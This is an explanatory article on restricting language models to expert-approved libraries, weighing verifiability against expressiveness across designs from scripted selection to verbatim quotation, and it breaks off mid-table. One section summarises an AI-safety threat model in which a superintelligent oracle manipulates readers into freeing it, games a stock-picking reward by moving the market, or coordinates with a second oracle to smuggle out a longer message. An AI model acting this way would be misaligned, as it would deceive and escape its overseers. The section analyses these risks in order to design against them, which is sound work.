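# Limiting Language Models to Expert-Approved Content: What Is Gained in Verifiability and Lost in Expressiveness

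## What it means to limit a model to approved content

A large language model is a program that generates text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on these models and will answer almost any question, but some of their answers contain hallucinations, which are false or unsupported statements presented as fact. Where a mistake can hurt someone, as in health advice, some developers have tried limiting the system to a collection of texts that experts wrote or reviewed. The system can give users only those texts, or something it derives from them under fixed rules.

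Approved content is text that named experts have reviewed and released for a system to use, and a library is the finite collection of such text that the system may draw on. Limiting a model to a library reduces expressiveness, the range of answers the system can give and so the range of questions and situations it can meet. It increases verifiability, which is how easily and reliably a person can establish that sources support an output. How much expressiveness is lost for a given gain in verifiability depends heavily on the design.

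### How a language model writes

A model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given the text so far, it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one. The standard textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) illustrates this with the opening "So long and thanks for" and a toy vocabulary of four words. "All" gets a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. The software draws one word at random in these proportions, adds it to the text, and repeats the computation for the next position. About a third of the time it draws "the", and the sentence then continues differently than it would after "all". A paragraph takes a few hundred such draws, and each depends on all the earlier ones.

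Developers can make the draw less random by lowering the temperature, a setting that divides the scores before they become probabilities. In the textbook's example, a temperature of 0.5 raises the probability of "all" to 0.59, and a temperature of 0.1 raises it to 0.95. At zero the model always picks the most probable token, so in theory the same prompt yields the same text every time. But *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) reports that exact repeats at temperature zero still gave distinct outputs in about 24% of runs with gpt-4o-mini and 9% with llama3.1-8b, both models from 2024. Altered versions of the prompts raised those shares to 57% and 27%. At a temperature of 0.7, almost every run gave a new answer. Even with perfect repeatability, an answer would be known in advance only if someone had already asked the question in exactly the same words.

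A minority of models start from masked or random text and refine many tokens at once, instead of writing from left to right. *How To Build A Modern Diffusion Language Model* (Kuleshov, Arriola and colleagues, 2026) describes such systems, including Mercury 2 and Google's Gemma Diffusion. This method makes them faster but does not shrink the set of texts they could produce.

Nobody can read all of a model's possible outputs in advance because there are too many. A vocabulary of |V| tokens allows |V|^N different texts of N tokens. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and a reply of 200 tokens, the number of possible texts has 940 digits. Nearly all of them are gibberish, but nobody has a list of the ones that aren't.

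### From selection to open generation

*The Extractive-Abstractive Spectrum* (Worledge, Hashimoto and Guestrin, 2024) gives exact definitions of several designs between handing over a source and writing freely. It splits an answer into units, usually sentences. If u is one unit and Q is the set of source passages cited for it, each design is a rule about how u relates to Q.

In selection, u is a passage of Q, and in the strictest case the system returns one library entry unchanged. (Worledge and colleagues call this "extractive" and have search results in mind.) Quotation joins several clearly marked, word-for-word passages with a few connecting words. Paraphrase changes the wording but must keep exactly the same information, so that u and Q imply each other. The system may not drop a fact, skip a step of reasoning or add a claim. Entailed rewriting requires only that Q imply u, so u may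 leave things out, combine passages and draw conclusions from them. In open generation, u may say more than Q. Any claim with a citation should still follow from the cited source, but other claims need no citation, and an answer with no citations also counts as open generation.

The table applies the five rules to the question "What is the diameter of Jupiter's largest moon?" The two source passages are shortened from an example by Worledge and colleagues, and the reworded answers are illustrations.

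| Design | Relation of u to Q | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Selection | u = q, a single passage of Q | "Ganymede has a diameter of 3270 miles (5,268 km)" |
| Quotation | Q ⇔ u, with every passage word for word inside u | "Jupiter's moon Ganymede is the largest moon in our solar system", and it "has a diameter of 3270 miles (5,268 km)" |
| Paraphrase | Q ⇔ u, in new words | Ganymede, which belongs to Jupiter, is bigger than any other moon in the solar system and measures 3,270 miles (5,268 km) across. |
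| Entailed rewriting | Q ⇒ u | Jupiter's largest moon is 5,268 km across. |
| Open generation | u may say more than Q | Jupiter's largest moon is Ganymede, 5,268 km across, which Galileo discovered in 1610. |

The selected passage is enough only for a reader who already knows that Ganymede is the moon in question. The entailed answer requires the small inference that the largest moon in the solar system, which orbits Jupiter, must also be Jupiter's largest. The open answer happens to be true, but neither passage supports its clause about Galileo, and a reader could not tell from the answer alone if the date were false.

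Banning inference in paraphrase can leave a question unanswered. Worledge and colleagues built versions of these designs on GPT-4 and asked whether two films had directors from the same country. The paraphrased answer spent four sentences on the films and their directors without giving a yes or no, while the entailed answer opened with "No". But the entailment rule, Q ⇒ u, permits any omission, including the part closest to what the person asked. When the question was how often a person with diabetes should check their blood sugar, the quoted answer began with a passage saying that checks may be necessary throughout the day. The entailed answer dropped that passage and advised checking as often as the doctor recommends, which does follow from the sources.

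None of these definitions requires Q to be correct. Worledge and colleagues took many of their sources from Google searches and assumed, within reason, that they were trustworthy. A system limited to approved content must meet a second condition, that every passage in Q comes from the library. The definitions are requirements that a given system may not meet. A program can enforce the wording of selections and quotations by comparing strings, but when a sentence is reworded, a person or another program has to judge whether the implication holds.

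### Scripted chatbots, retrieval and RAG

The restrictive designs came first. Joseph Weizenbaum's ELIZA (1966) matched keywords in a user's message to scripted replies. Later chatbots used larger sets of rules and software that sorted each message into one of a number of "intents", while FAQ retrieval returned the stored answer whose question best matched the user's. *Lighthouse* (Aydin, Williams and colleagues, 2026), an account of a chatbot for civil rights archives in South Carolina, calls such systems "answer-closed" because developers write, vet or configure every response before deployment. *The Efficacy of Rule-Based Versus Large Language Model-Based Chatbots in Alleviating Symptoms* (Du, Ren and colleagues, 2025) makes the same distinction, describing rule-based chatbots as following preset paths and unable to generate their own content. Large language models write new replies, so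 there is no longer any assurance that someone has seen a reply before the user does. In 2020, Patrick Lewis and colleagues introduced retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which retrieves stored text for the model to draw on but still lets the model write the reply.

RAG fetches passages for each question and gives them to the model, which writes an answer from them. Tang, Li and colleagues (2026) describe the steps in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Agentic Era*. The developer first splits the documents into chunks and builds a searchable index. When a question comes in, the system may rephrase or divide it, then searches the index for matching chunks and places the best ones in the prompt beside the question. The developer can update the information available to the system by changing the documents, without changing the model. In the original pipelines, the designer fixed the order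 of these steps. In newer "agentic" versions, the model determines at run time whether to search, what to search for and how often.

RAG over approved documents limits what the model reads, but the model still draws every token of its answer from the full vocabulary. Schreieder, Schopf and Färber (2025), in *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation*, a survey of 134 papers, point out that developers of RAG systems instruct the model to rely only on the retrieved documents, but that standard RAG does not link claims to sources without an added mechanism. Depending on the instructions and any later checks, the output can be anything from quotation to open generation. Some authors use the term more broadly. In *Reaching the last mile?* (2026), a study of how EU medical device rules apply to patient chatbots, RAG means fetching the most relevant answer from a pre-approved collection, with summary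 or paraphrase by a model as an optional extra. A buyer therefore cannot tell from a vendor's statement that a product "uses RAG on vetted sources" which row of the table applies.

### A measure of expressiveness

One crude way to compare designs is to count the different outputs a system can give and take the base-2 logarithm, which expresses the count in bits. A choice among 1,000 library entries carries about 10 bits. A 200-token reply over a vocabulary of 50,000 carries up to 15.6 bits per token, or about 3,100 bits in total. Enlarging the library barely narrows the gap, because each doubling adds one bit and even a million entries give only about 20.

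Quotation is an intermediate case. If a system can combine any five of 1,000 approved passages in any order, it has about 10^15 possible answers, or 50 bits. Experts can read all the passages but only a tiny fraction of the arrangements.

Real models stay far below the 3,100-bit ceiling. *LLM Probability Concentration* (Yang, Li and Holtzman, 2025) estimated the "branching factor" of several models, which is the effective number of plausible next tokens at each step. For Llama-3-70B-Instruct, a 2024 model, it was 1.28 on science and mathematics exam questions. At that rate, a 200-token answer to one fixed prompt carries about 71 bits, the equivalent of some 3 × 10^21 equally likely answers. This figure measures the variety left once the question is known, whereas the 10 bits and the 3,100 bits cover all questions together. A selection system that always returns its best match gives only one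 answer to each question, so its comparable figure is 0 bits.

A measure in bits depends on the number of possible strings, regardless of their meaning. Two wordings of the same advice count as two outputs, and a new entry on a dangerous drug interaction adds no more than a new entry on parking. The measure is useful for estimating the order of magnitude, which determines whether a team of reviewers could ever finish.

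### Approval before release and checking on reading

Discussions of these systems tend to conflate two senses of verifiability. One is approval of every possible output before release. *Reaching the last mile?* explains that a manufacturer can review, document and clinically validate all scripted replies in advance. Generated replies do not exist until someone asks a question, so they are hard to validate fully. RAG falls between the two, because a reviewer can trace an answer to its source documents but the manufacturer still has to validate the matching software.

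The other sense concerns a single answer as someone reads it, and depends heavily on how the answer is presented. Schreieder and colleagues explain that a citation directly after a claim lets the reader check that claim. A quotation or highlighted passage also shows which words of the source are supposed to support it. With an exact quotation, the reader only has to check that it hasn't been taken out of context. If the source is reworded, the reader also has to compare the new wording with the original. In the human evaluation by Worledge and colleagues, checking took longer as answers moved further from their sources.

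A system can have expert approval without being checkable by its readers, or the reverse. A panel of specialists may have approved a scripted reply that names no source, but the patient who reads it has nothing to check it against. A freely written answer with accurate quotations is easy to check, though no expert saw it before it went out. The work also falls to different people. Experts approve each entry once and again at each revision, whereas readers have to check every answer, and the plenty who skip this step are not protected by having the option. Aydin and colleagues cite earlier work in which the mere presence of citations raised users' trust even when the citations were random.

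Neither sense establishes that a text suits the person who receives it. *Reaching the last mile?* gives the example of advice to exercise and eat healthily, which is sound for most people but can be wrong for someone with anorexia nervosa. The reviewer who approved the advice made no error, because the harm comes from giving it to that particular reader. Other questions have no general answer to approve. "Can I drink wine while on my stroke medication?" depends on the drug, the treatment plan and the patient's other conditions. Even if a library held a correct entry for every anticoagulant on the market, the system would still have to find the entry for the one this patient takes.

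## Choosing an answer from a fixed library

Experts can read a selection system's whole library before release, so most later errors come from choosing the wrong entry or failing to notice that none fits.

### From message to entry

*Benchmark Data and Evaluation Framework for Intent Discovery Around COVID-19 Vaccine Hesitancy* (Gretz, Toledo and colleagues, 2022) describes VIRA, a chatbot that answered questions about COVID-19 vaccines and followed all the usual steps. A team from IBM, Johns Hopkins and New York University launched it in July 2021. Medical and public health experts wrote and vetted the replies. The library covered 181 intents, each a short question or statement, such as "Does the vaccine impact pregnancy?", that stands for every message with the same meaning.

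VIRA checked each message against a list of abusive words and separated greetings and goodbyes from real questions. A classifier then scored each question against all 181 intents. If the highest score reached 0.296, VIRA chose at random from several expert-written replies for that intent. Otherwise, the user got the fallback, a menu of the three highest-scoring intents with an option to say that none fitted.

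To train the classifier, the team asked crowd workers to phrase each intent in three ways, as if they were talking to a knowledgeable friend. This gave 7,990 phrasings after cleaning. The threshold of 0.296 was the lowest value at which more than 85% of the classifier's picks were right on a tuning set. On a separate test set, 88% of its picks were right. It found the right intent for 77% of all test messages, picked a wrong one for 10–11%, and sent the other 12–13% to the fallback. A higher threshold would turn some wrong picks into fallbacks, but also some right ones.

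People wrote nearly all of these test messages by rephrasing an intent they had just read, so every message had a correct entry in the library. The figures are therefore weak evidence of how VIRA handled questions that nobody had foreseen.

Other systems compare texts instead of training a classifier. They turn the message and each stored question into an embedding, a list of numbers computed so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Similarity is usually measured by treating two lists as vectors and taking the cosine of the angle between them, a·b / (|a||b|), which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Elahimanesh, Salehi and colleagues (2023), in *From Words and Exercises to Wellness*, used this method in a Farsi chatbot that teaches a self-help technique. They wrote 140 question-and-answer pairs by hand, and the chatbot returned the answer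 whose question was most similar to the user's. It found the right answer for 80% of test queries, which the team had made by rewording the stored questions.

The same chatbot drew its ordinary conversation from a fixed pool of 152,000 utterances, but a fine-tuned language model had written them, so experts had not necessarily approved them.

A large language model can also do the matching. *Efficient Out-of-Scope Detection in Dialogue Systems via Uncertainty-Driven LLM Routing* (2025) describes a system in which a small classifier handles the clear cases and passes uncertain messages to a language model. The language model sees the few most likely intents and either picks one or labels the message "out of scope". To teach it to reject a whole list, the training data includes each message a second time, with candidate intents that leave out the right one. The model outputs only a label, so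 a user would still see only stored text.

### Decoding along a prefix tree

A language model can also write token by token while software ensures that the result is one of the permitted texts. The software stores these texts in a prefix tree, or trie, where texts that begin the same way share a path until they differ. *Trie Automata for Constrained Decoding over Large Finite Sets* (Xu and Bouyarmane, 2026) gives the example of three permitted labels: medical_billing, medical_coding and medical_records. The first token must be "medical" and the second must be "_bill", "_cod" or "_rec", after which only one label is possible. At each step, the software sets the probability of every token the trie doesn't allow to zero and rescales the remaining probabilities, and the model chooses from the allowed tokens.

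The program enforces the restriction, so it holds no matter what the model generates or the user types. For long entries, the model can write a short code, and the software prints the matching text. *Vectorizing the Trie* (2026) describes this kind of decoding for recommendation systems, where a model could otherwise invent codes for items that do not exist. Library size is no longer much of an obstacle. Xu and Bouyarmane report that commercial services struggled with lists of more than about 120 to 1,000 values, but their method prepares a list of 10,000 in under a tenth of a second.

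Google put prefix trees into a mass product about a decade ago. *Smart Reply* (Kannan, Kurach and colleagues, 2016) describes how the company's Inbox email app suggested three short responses that a user could send with one tap. The app used an LSTM, an older type of neural network that also predicts text one token at a time. The model was trained on real email, so its most probable response could be one such as "thanks hon!" or "Leave me alone". The team therefore collected frequent sentences from anonymised mail, grouped them by meaning with the help of software, and had human raters check the groups. This vetting was lighter than expert approval because the raters judged only whether a sentence belonged with the others in its group.

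Because scoring every stored response for every email would have taken too long, the software moved through the tree from left to right and kept only the most probable beginnings at each step. It found the same best response as exhaustive scoring 93% of the time when it kept 16 beginnings and 99% of the time when it kept 128.

Smart Reply had two safeguards that many chatbots lack. The first was a separate network that estimated whether the user was likely to send a short reply, and the app showed suggestions for only about 11% of messages. *Efficient Natural Language Response Suggestion for Smart Reply* (2017) describes a later version that kept this check. The second safeguard was the user, who had to choose a suggestion before anything was sent. When people used a suggestion, they picked the top one only 45% of the time and the second or third otherwise. A chatbot that returns only its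 best match doesn't let the user choose a different reply.

Blocking tokens one at a time can also distort the choice among permitted texts. *Efficient and Asymptotically Unbiased Constrained Decoding for Large Language Models* (Ye, Jain and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a shopper who wants something related to soccer shoes. The permitted list contains "soccer gloves", "used soccer shoes" and "used shirts", but not "soccer shoes". The model gives "soccer" a probability of 0.6 as the first word, mostly because "shoes" is likely to follow. But the list allows only "gloves" after "soccer" as a first word, so the output is "soccer gloves" 60% of the time, even though the unrestricted model gave that phrase a probability of 0.06. "Used soccer shoes", which had a probability of 0.324, comes out only 36% of the time. Rescaling the probabilities of whole phrases instead would have produced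 "soccer gloves" about 15% of the time.

Ye and colleagues correct this by discarding some of the drafts. Their program records the share of the probability that survived the blocking at each step, then accepts the draft with a probability equal to the product of these shares. "Soccer gloves" is accepted one time in ten and "used soccer shoes" nine times in ten, which restores the original ratio. They tested the method with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small model from 2024, on picking the right names from a list of 4.6 million. The relevance score was 0.340 without any restriction, 0.600 with a plain prefix tree, and 0.735 with their method.

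A permitted answer can still be wrong. Xu and Bouyarmane had two open models from 2025, Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b, sort messages and questions into fixed categories on four standard tests. With the tree, every output was a valid category. When the models answered directly, the share of correct outputs ranged from 42% to 81%. On one test, the tree lowered Qwen3-8B's accuracy from 72% to 63%. Reasoning in free text before the restricted choice raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy on all four tests but lowered gpt-oss-20b's on all four.

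### Rejecting every entry

Suppose a library holds three approved replies, and the probabilities that a model would write them in response to a message are 0.004, 0.001 and 0.0001. A system that must return one of the three rescales these probabilities to add up to one. The table compares this message with a second one, for which each probability before rescaling is a hundred times as high.

| | Message 1, model's probability | Message 1, rescaled | Message 2, model's probability | Message 2, rescaled |
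|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reply A | 0.004 | 0.78 | 0.4 | 0.78 |
| Reply B | 0.001 | 0.20 | 0.1 | 0.20 |
| Reply C | 0.0001 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| All three | 0.0051 | 1 | 0.51 | 1 |

The rescaled figures only compare the library's entries with each other, so the two messages look the same and reply A seems a confident choice for both. For the first message, however, the model assigned the three replies a combined probability of only about 0.5%, with the other 99.5% on texts outside the library. Perhaps none of the three replies answers the question. The system therefore needs a separate test of whether the best entry is good enough.

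A cut-off on the unscaled probability doesn't work well. Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021), in *Surface Form Competition*, explain that different wordings of one idea compete for the same probability. If the right answer is "computer" but the model would more often write "PC", "computer" gets a low score. Length also lowers the score. A reply of 40 tokens, each with a probability of 0.8, has a total probability of about 0.00013, however well it fits. So the 0.5% in the example might mean that no reply fits, or only that the experts phrased things differently from the model.

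This competition can change which entry comes first. *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023) shows that this cannot happen if the probability outside the list is smaller than the gap between the top two entries. In the example, the gap is 0.003 and the probability outside the list is 0.995, so this guarantee does not apply.

Developers can instead add "none of these" to the list and tell the model when to use it. *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA* (Kim and Jung, 2026) tested how well current models do this. The study removed the correct option from each of 1,118 multiple-choice mathematics questions and told the models to abstain if no listed option was valid. Models lost a point for a wrong pick and nothing for abstaining. GPT-5 still picked a wrong option 12% of the time, and Claude Sonnet 5 21%. Across the nine models, the rate ranged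 from 10% for Gemini 3.0 Flash to 52% for GPT-4.1-nano.

Ignorance of the mathematics explains only a small part of this. GPT-5 still chose a wrong option 10% of the time, and Claude Sonnet 5 19% of the time, on questions they had answered correctly in every earlier run. The wording of the instruction made a large difference. On questions it reliably solved, Gemini 3.0 Flash chose a wrong option 9% of the time when the prompt said there might be no valid option, and 31% of the time when the prompt mentioned only the penalty. Changing the size of the penalty had little effect.

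Mathematics is a favourable subject for such a test because wrong options are clearly wrong, whereas a library entry may be partly relevant. GPT-5-mini chose an invalid option 47% of the time on a smaller set of questions from many subjects, compared with 14% in mathematics, though the two sets differ in too many ways for a strict comparison.

Some companies now sell "decision models", which return a probability for each item on a list instead of writing text. In *When Multiple Choices Are Correct*, Munot (2026) tested three in October 2026: Jev, Liquid d1 and GPT-6 Luna Decisions. When a list contained no correct choice, Jev and Liquid d1 answered anyway, and their average confidence ranged from 0.49 to 0.87 across sets of questions.

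Thresholds also caused trouble when several entries were correct. One question asked which of two tennis players was older, and answering it required two passages from the list, each giving one player's date of birth. All three models gave one passage a probability above 0.90 and the other a probability below 0.10. A threshold of 0.25, which Jev's developer uses in an example, would have dropped the second passage. Even five identical copies of a correct entry got very unequal probabilities. A library with overlapping entries will have the same problem if the system is supposed to return everything relevant.

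Developers should set the threshold using realistic messages, including many that the library cannot answer, rather than choosing a round number that looks like high confidence. How strict it should be depends on how often no entry fits, which varies greatly between libraries, and on how harmful a wrong answer is compared with no answer.

### Approved text at the wrong moment

People wrote every line in advance for the scripted version of Tessa, a chatbot for preventing eating disorders. Tessa led users through eight short conversations on subjects such as media images, exercise and bingeing. It was intended for women aged 18 to 30 who were at risk of an eating disorder but did not have one. *The Challenges in Designing a Prevention Chatbot for Eating Disorders* (Chan, Fitzsimmons-Craft et al., 2022) examines its conversations with 2,409 people between September 2019 and May 2020, before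 an upgrade added generated text. Only 210 of these people had completed the screening survey, and most of the others arrived through social media.

The users wrote 52,129 comments. Every month from December 2019, seven of the researchers divided up the transcripts, and each read 4,000 to 5,000 lines in up to two hours. They had no scoring scheme. Each reader flagged exchanges that seemed wrong, and the whole team discussed them and wrote new lines. The reading took no more than 60 hours over six months, which is little time for a service with thousands of users.

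The most common failure occurred when users said things the script had not allowed for. When Tessa asked one user to name things that made them feel good about themselves, the user wrote that they hated their appearance and had no friends or achievements. Tessa replied, "Keep on recognizing your great qualities!" Tessa also asked users when they had felt best about their bodies. One person answered that it was when they were underweight and could see their bones, and Tessa gave its standard reply that it was "awesome" to recognize a moment of confidence. When a user gave "Don't eat" as a healthy eating goal, Tessa praised them for their hard work.

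The software also misread plain answers and common phrases. It took "No, sorry" for a yes. When a user wrote that negative conversations about their body were only "hurting myself", the phrase triggered the crisis module, which asked about suicidal thoughts. The exchange then looped for ten more lines, and the user never came back.

The team replaced most of the generic praise with neutral lines. For some prompts, they wrote separate replies to positive, negative and uncertain answers, and used tone-detection software to choose among them. They made vague prompts more explicit and turned off keyword triggers that the programme did not need, but they kept the crisis module because it might catch a real emergency. After 10 March 2020, they read another 26,305 lines of user comments and found only several minor errors.

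That is encouraging, but the people who wrote the fixes also judged them. Chan and colleagues did not measure how closely the judges agreed with each other, and they acknowledge that they don't know whether users noticed any improvement. Some of the fixes also avoided the problem instead of solving it. The new reply to a goal such as "Don't eat" no longer praised the goal, but thanked the user for taking the time to think about it. It did not address the possibility that the user was planning to starve, because a reply that is safe after any message can respond to very little of what a particular person wrote.

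Sharp, Torous and West (2023), in *Ethical Challenges in AI Approaches to Eating Disorders*, instead blame Tessa's proprietary algorithm for detecting tone. They argue that this algorithm meant Tessa was not truly rule-based, and they cite the misplaced praise as evidence. Chan and colleagues do call their chatbot a hybrid, but they list the praise as a standard scripted reply and present tone detection as the remedy. A bot without such an algorithm would therefore probably have sent the same human-written reply.

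Selecting from approved replies thus shifts the errors from the content of a reply to its fit with the user's message. "Keep on recognizing your great qualities!" would pass expert review and is a good answer to someone who has just listed three of them, but it does not suit every message. *Reaching the last mile?* describes validating scripted replies in advance, but this cannot cover every pairing of a reply with a message, because users can write anything. When VIRA picked wrongly, it likewise gave the user a sound answer to a different question.

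Experts can narrow the gap by approving each line together with the conditions for sending it, as Tessa's team did with its separate replies. Software must then detect each condition, and it can fail, as it did with "No, sorry". Someone still has to read the transcripts after release, because messages that nobody thought of appear only there.

### The oracle with a list of answers

Writers on AI safety have proposed the same restriction against a much more extreme danger. They use the term "oracle" for an AI that can act on the world only by answering questions. A very capable oracle might still get its way by manipulating the people who read its answers. In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) assume a worst case in which the oracle is superintelligent, earns its highest reward by escaping, and has at least one possible answer that would lead people to release it. If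 it can write anything, it will give that answer.

Armstrong and O'Rourke's "low-bandwidth oracle" can only pick from a list L, and its designers have made sure that nothing on L could lead to an escape. In the extreme case, L contains only "yes" and "no". This protects against manipulation through the content of an answer without requiring the system to be honest or well trained. Unlike a chatbot developer, who is guarding against mistakes, Armstrong and O'Rourke are guarding against a system that may be trying to do harm.

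Armstrong and O'Rourke add a reward for accuracy, because the list alone does not make the oracle choose well. Suppose L is a list of companies and the question is which stock will do best over the next week. If the chosen company comes r-th out of |L|, the oracle receives (|L| − r) / (|L| − 1), which is 1 for the best performer and 0 for the worst. But people will read the answer before the week is over. If investors rush to buy the named stock, they help make the answer correct, so the reward gives the oracle an incentive to name whichever company's stock it can push up most. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore recommend questions whose best answer stays the same once people have heard it.

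The proposal also leaves open how to establish that L is safe. This is easy if L contains only "yes" and "no", but much harder if L is a long list of paragraphs, particularly if the person checking it has to anticipate the tricks of a model cleverer than they are. One suggestion is to estimate the length of the shortest dangerous message and permit only shorter ones. Designers unsure of that length would have to choose a much smaller list than they would like.

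Answers that are safe individually can also be dangerous in combination. Armstrong and O'Rourke suppose that any message of up to 5 bits is safe, but that a question has 1,024 possible answers and so needs 10 bits. If two oracles each supply half the answer, and nobody can check the first half before the second arrives, together they can send a message that neither could have sent alone. A single oracle could do the same over several questions if it was optimizing for later rewards, so each reward must depend only on the current answer. Expert approval has the same weakness in an ordinary conversation, because experts approve entries one at a time and a user may read ten in a row.

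## Quoting approved sources word for word

A selection system returns a whole entry even when only one sentence of it answers the question. A quotation system can quote just that sentence and combine it with sentences from other entries, so the same library answers more questions. To guarantee that the quoted words come from the source, developers can either have the model write out the quotation and a program check it against the source, or have the model only point to a passage and a program copy the text into the answer.

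### Checking a quotation the model has written

To check quotations by string matching, the developer gives the model the source passages and tells it to put every quotation between markers. A program then searches the source for the exact text between each pair of markers. If it finds no match, the developer can delete the quotation, have the model try again, or show the quotation with a warning.

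A strict comparison would reject a quotation over a missing comma, so Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, removed punctuation and capitalization from both texts before comparing them. This does little harm with the short stories they used, but it would be dangerous with drug leaflets. Without its decimal point, "2.5 mg" becomes "25 mg", so a quotation with ten times the right dose could pass. The program also checks only text the model has marked as a quotation, so unmarked quotations go unchecked.

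Software can instead make quotations match their source while the model writes. *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, 2022) describes an early example, DeepMind's 280-billion-parameter GopherCite. The system sent the user's question to Google Search and gave the resulting pages to the model. The model wrote a claim in its own words, then the title of a page, then a quotation from that page. After brief training on examples that human raters had approved, the model copied quotations exactly about 75% of the time. To prevent the remaining errors, the software restricted the model to exact passages from the page whenever it was writing a quotation, much as a prefix tree restricts a selection system to its library.

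Copying a source exactly was easier than choosing a quotation that supported a good answer. Raters judged whether each answer was a plausible reply and whether the quotation was enough to establish it. On 121 questions from a Reddit forum for simple explanations, the original Gopher model, with a few examples in its prompt and its quotations restricted to exact copies, met both conditions only 21% of the time. Training on human preferences and picking the best of 16 drafts raised this to 67%. On 115 factual questions, the best version reached 80%, close to the 84% for reference answers that people paired with paragraphs from Wikipedia.

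GopherCite wrote its claim first and then a quotation to go with it. Menick and colleagues trained it to make the two consistent, but they did not try to ensure that the claim was based on the quotation. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to elicit popular falsehoods, raters found 59% of its answers plausible and supported, but only 22% truthful and informative. For example, when asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, GopherCite answered "wings" and quoted a page about the company's slogan.

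An approved library would exclude many bad sources, but an exact quotation from it could still mislead. A vaccine leaflet may print a myth to refute it, and a quotation of the myth alone would match the leaflet exactly.

Developers can also train a model to quote more often. *Verifiable by Design* (2024) describes Quote-Tuning, which samples several answers from a model and groups them into pairs. In each pair, the preferred answer is the one with more text copied from a chosen collection. Training on these pairs made LLaMA2-7B-Chat (2023) quote more from Wikipedia when answering factual questions. The method makes quotation more likely but doesn't guarantee it, so a developer who promises exact wording would still need the string check.

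### Letting a program insert the text

With insertion, software divides the approved documents into passages and numbers them. The model reads the question and the numbered passages, then outputs the numbers of the passages to quote. A program looks up each number and prints the stored text. The model never writes the quoted words, so it cannot misquote them. Simon Willison, a software developer, credits Matt Yeung with describing this pattern under the name "Deterministic Quoting".

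Anthropic sells a version of this method as a feature called Citations, which splits documents into sentences and has its model Claude write an answer with references to those sentences. Software extracts the cited text, so Anthropic states in its documentation that citations are "guaranteed to contain valid pointers".

The guarantee covers the pointers but not the sentences Claude writes around them. In one example, each field of a form needs a value and a citation. Anthropic tells developers to check for both because the software doesn't guarantee that either will be present.

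Insertion can also fail if the model gives the wrong passage number. A program can catch a number that doesn't exist, but not one that belongs to the wrong passage. Splitting a document into sentences can separate a statement from its exception, or leave a passage that begins with "It" and doesn't show what "it" refers to.

The same method works for single facts in a table. Torroba Hennigen, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Towards verifiable text generation with symbolic references*, had models write reports of basketball games with placeholders, such as one for the visiting team's city, and a program filled in the values. Three of the researchers checked the placeholders in reports on 20 games. GPT-3.5 had chosen the right field 99.8% of the time and GPT-4 99.5%. A simpler program, which searched the finished reports for values from the table and linked each one to a matching field, was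 right only 35% of the time for GPT-3.5 and 46% for GPT-4, because the same number can appear in many fields. String matching can likewise show that a number or short phrase occurs in a source without showing which occurrence the model meant.

When a placeholder matched no field, the program printed "undefined". This happened in at most 4% of outputs across the tests of biographies, obituaries and game reports. Writing with placeholders also made some answers worse. On 32 questions about company finances, GPT-3.5 gave 30 acceptable answers when it wrote freely and 21 with placeholders. GPT-4 dropped only from 30 to 28.

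Finding the right passage is much harder in long documents. In *ACL-Verbatim*, Recski, Tóth and colleagues (2026) built a system that answers queries with exact passages from more than 100,000 research papers on language processing. To test the choice of passages, they retrieved five sections of text for each of 20 queries and marked the words that helped answer the query. Of the 100 sections, 53 contained nothing relevant.

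The best system was a small classifier with 150 million parameters that labels each token as evidence or not. About 65% of the words it quoted were ones the researchers had marked, and it found 45% of all the marked words. This gives an F1 score of 53.6, where 100 is perfect agreement. The best large language model, GLM-5, scored 48.7. Another model, Mistral Small, found 73% of the marked words when its prompt encouraged longer passages, but only 34% of what it quoted was relevant. It quoted from 65 of the 100 sections, including many from which it should have quoted nothing. For a query about the number of downsampled training examples in hate speech detection, several systems quoted dataset sizes word for word from a section that never mentioned downsampling.

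The test is small, a language model wrote the queries, and the researchers did the marking. They acknowledge that the judgements were subjective, so some of the low scores may reflect disagreement about where a useful passage begins and ends. *ACL-Verbatim* describes its system as "hallucination-free" in its title, but a user could still receive an irrelevant passage, or miss the relevant one, without any hallucination in this sense.

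A word-for-word quotation matches the stored copy of a source, which may differ from the original. Recski and colleagues converted the papers from PDF, and their software replaced figures and some formulas with placeholder text. Experts who approve a library for quotation should therefore read the converted text, since that is what users will see.

### The words between the quotations

Most quoted answers need some connecting words, which the guarantee does not cover. Worledge and colleagues had GPT-4 write each quoted answer ten times and kept the version with the fewest unquoted words. Even then, only 82% of the words were inside quotations. The quotations averaged 14.5 words, so the model added roughly three of its own words per quotation. That is enough for "No, because" or "This also prevents", either of which could reverse or invent a claim.

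Accurate quotations from patient records can still mislead, as an example in *KR Labs at ArchEHR-QA 2025* (Kovács, Schmitt and Recski, 2025) shows. In the system it describes, Google's gemma-3-27b-it picked sentences from a patient's notes and wrote a template for the answer, and a program then inserted the sentences unchanged. The template in the example opens with "The emergency salvage repair was performed due to:" and three sentences from the notes follow. One mentions a ruptured aneurysm, which was the reason for the operation. Another describes how well the surgical wound was healing, which the model's introduction wrongly presents as a cause of the surgery.

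Kovács and colleagues' system scored 42.0 out of 100 in a 2025 competition, compared with 30.7 for the organisers' baseline, which used Llama-3.3-70B. The score combines how well a system chooses evidence with how similar its answer is to a reference answer. The system found 57% of the sentences that annotators considered essential, and the baseline found 22%. But only 48% of the sentences it cited were essential, compared with 72% for the baseline. The competition also limited answers to 75 words, so the model often had to summarise the assembled quotations, and those answers were no longer verbatim.

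A developer can close this gap by having experts write the connecting words as well. A fixed introduction such as "The approved leaflet contains these passages:" makes no medical claim. Torroba Hennigen and colleagues note that carefully written templates can strictly prevent hallucinations but take a lot of manual work and may sound robotic. A neutral introduction also leaves the reader to work out how the passages relate to each other and to the question.

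### Accurate quotations that mislead together

Suppose that experts have approved a leaflet for 500 mg painkiller tablets. The leaflet, invented for this example, has three relevant sentences:

| Section of the leaflet | Sentence |
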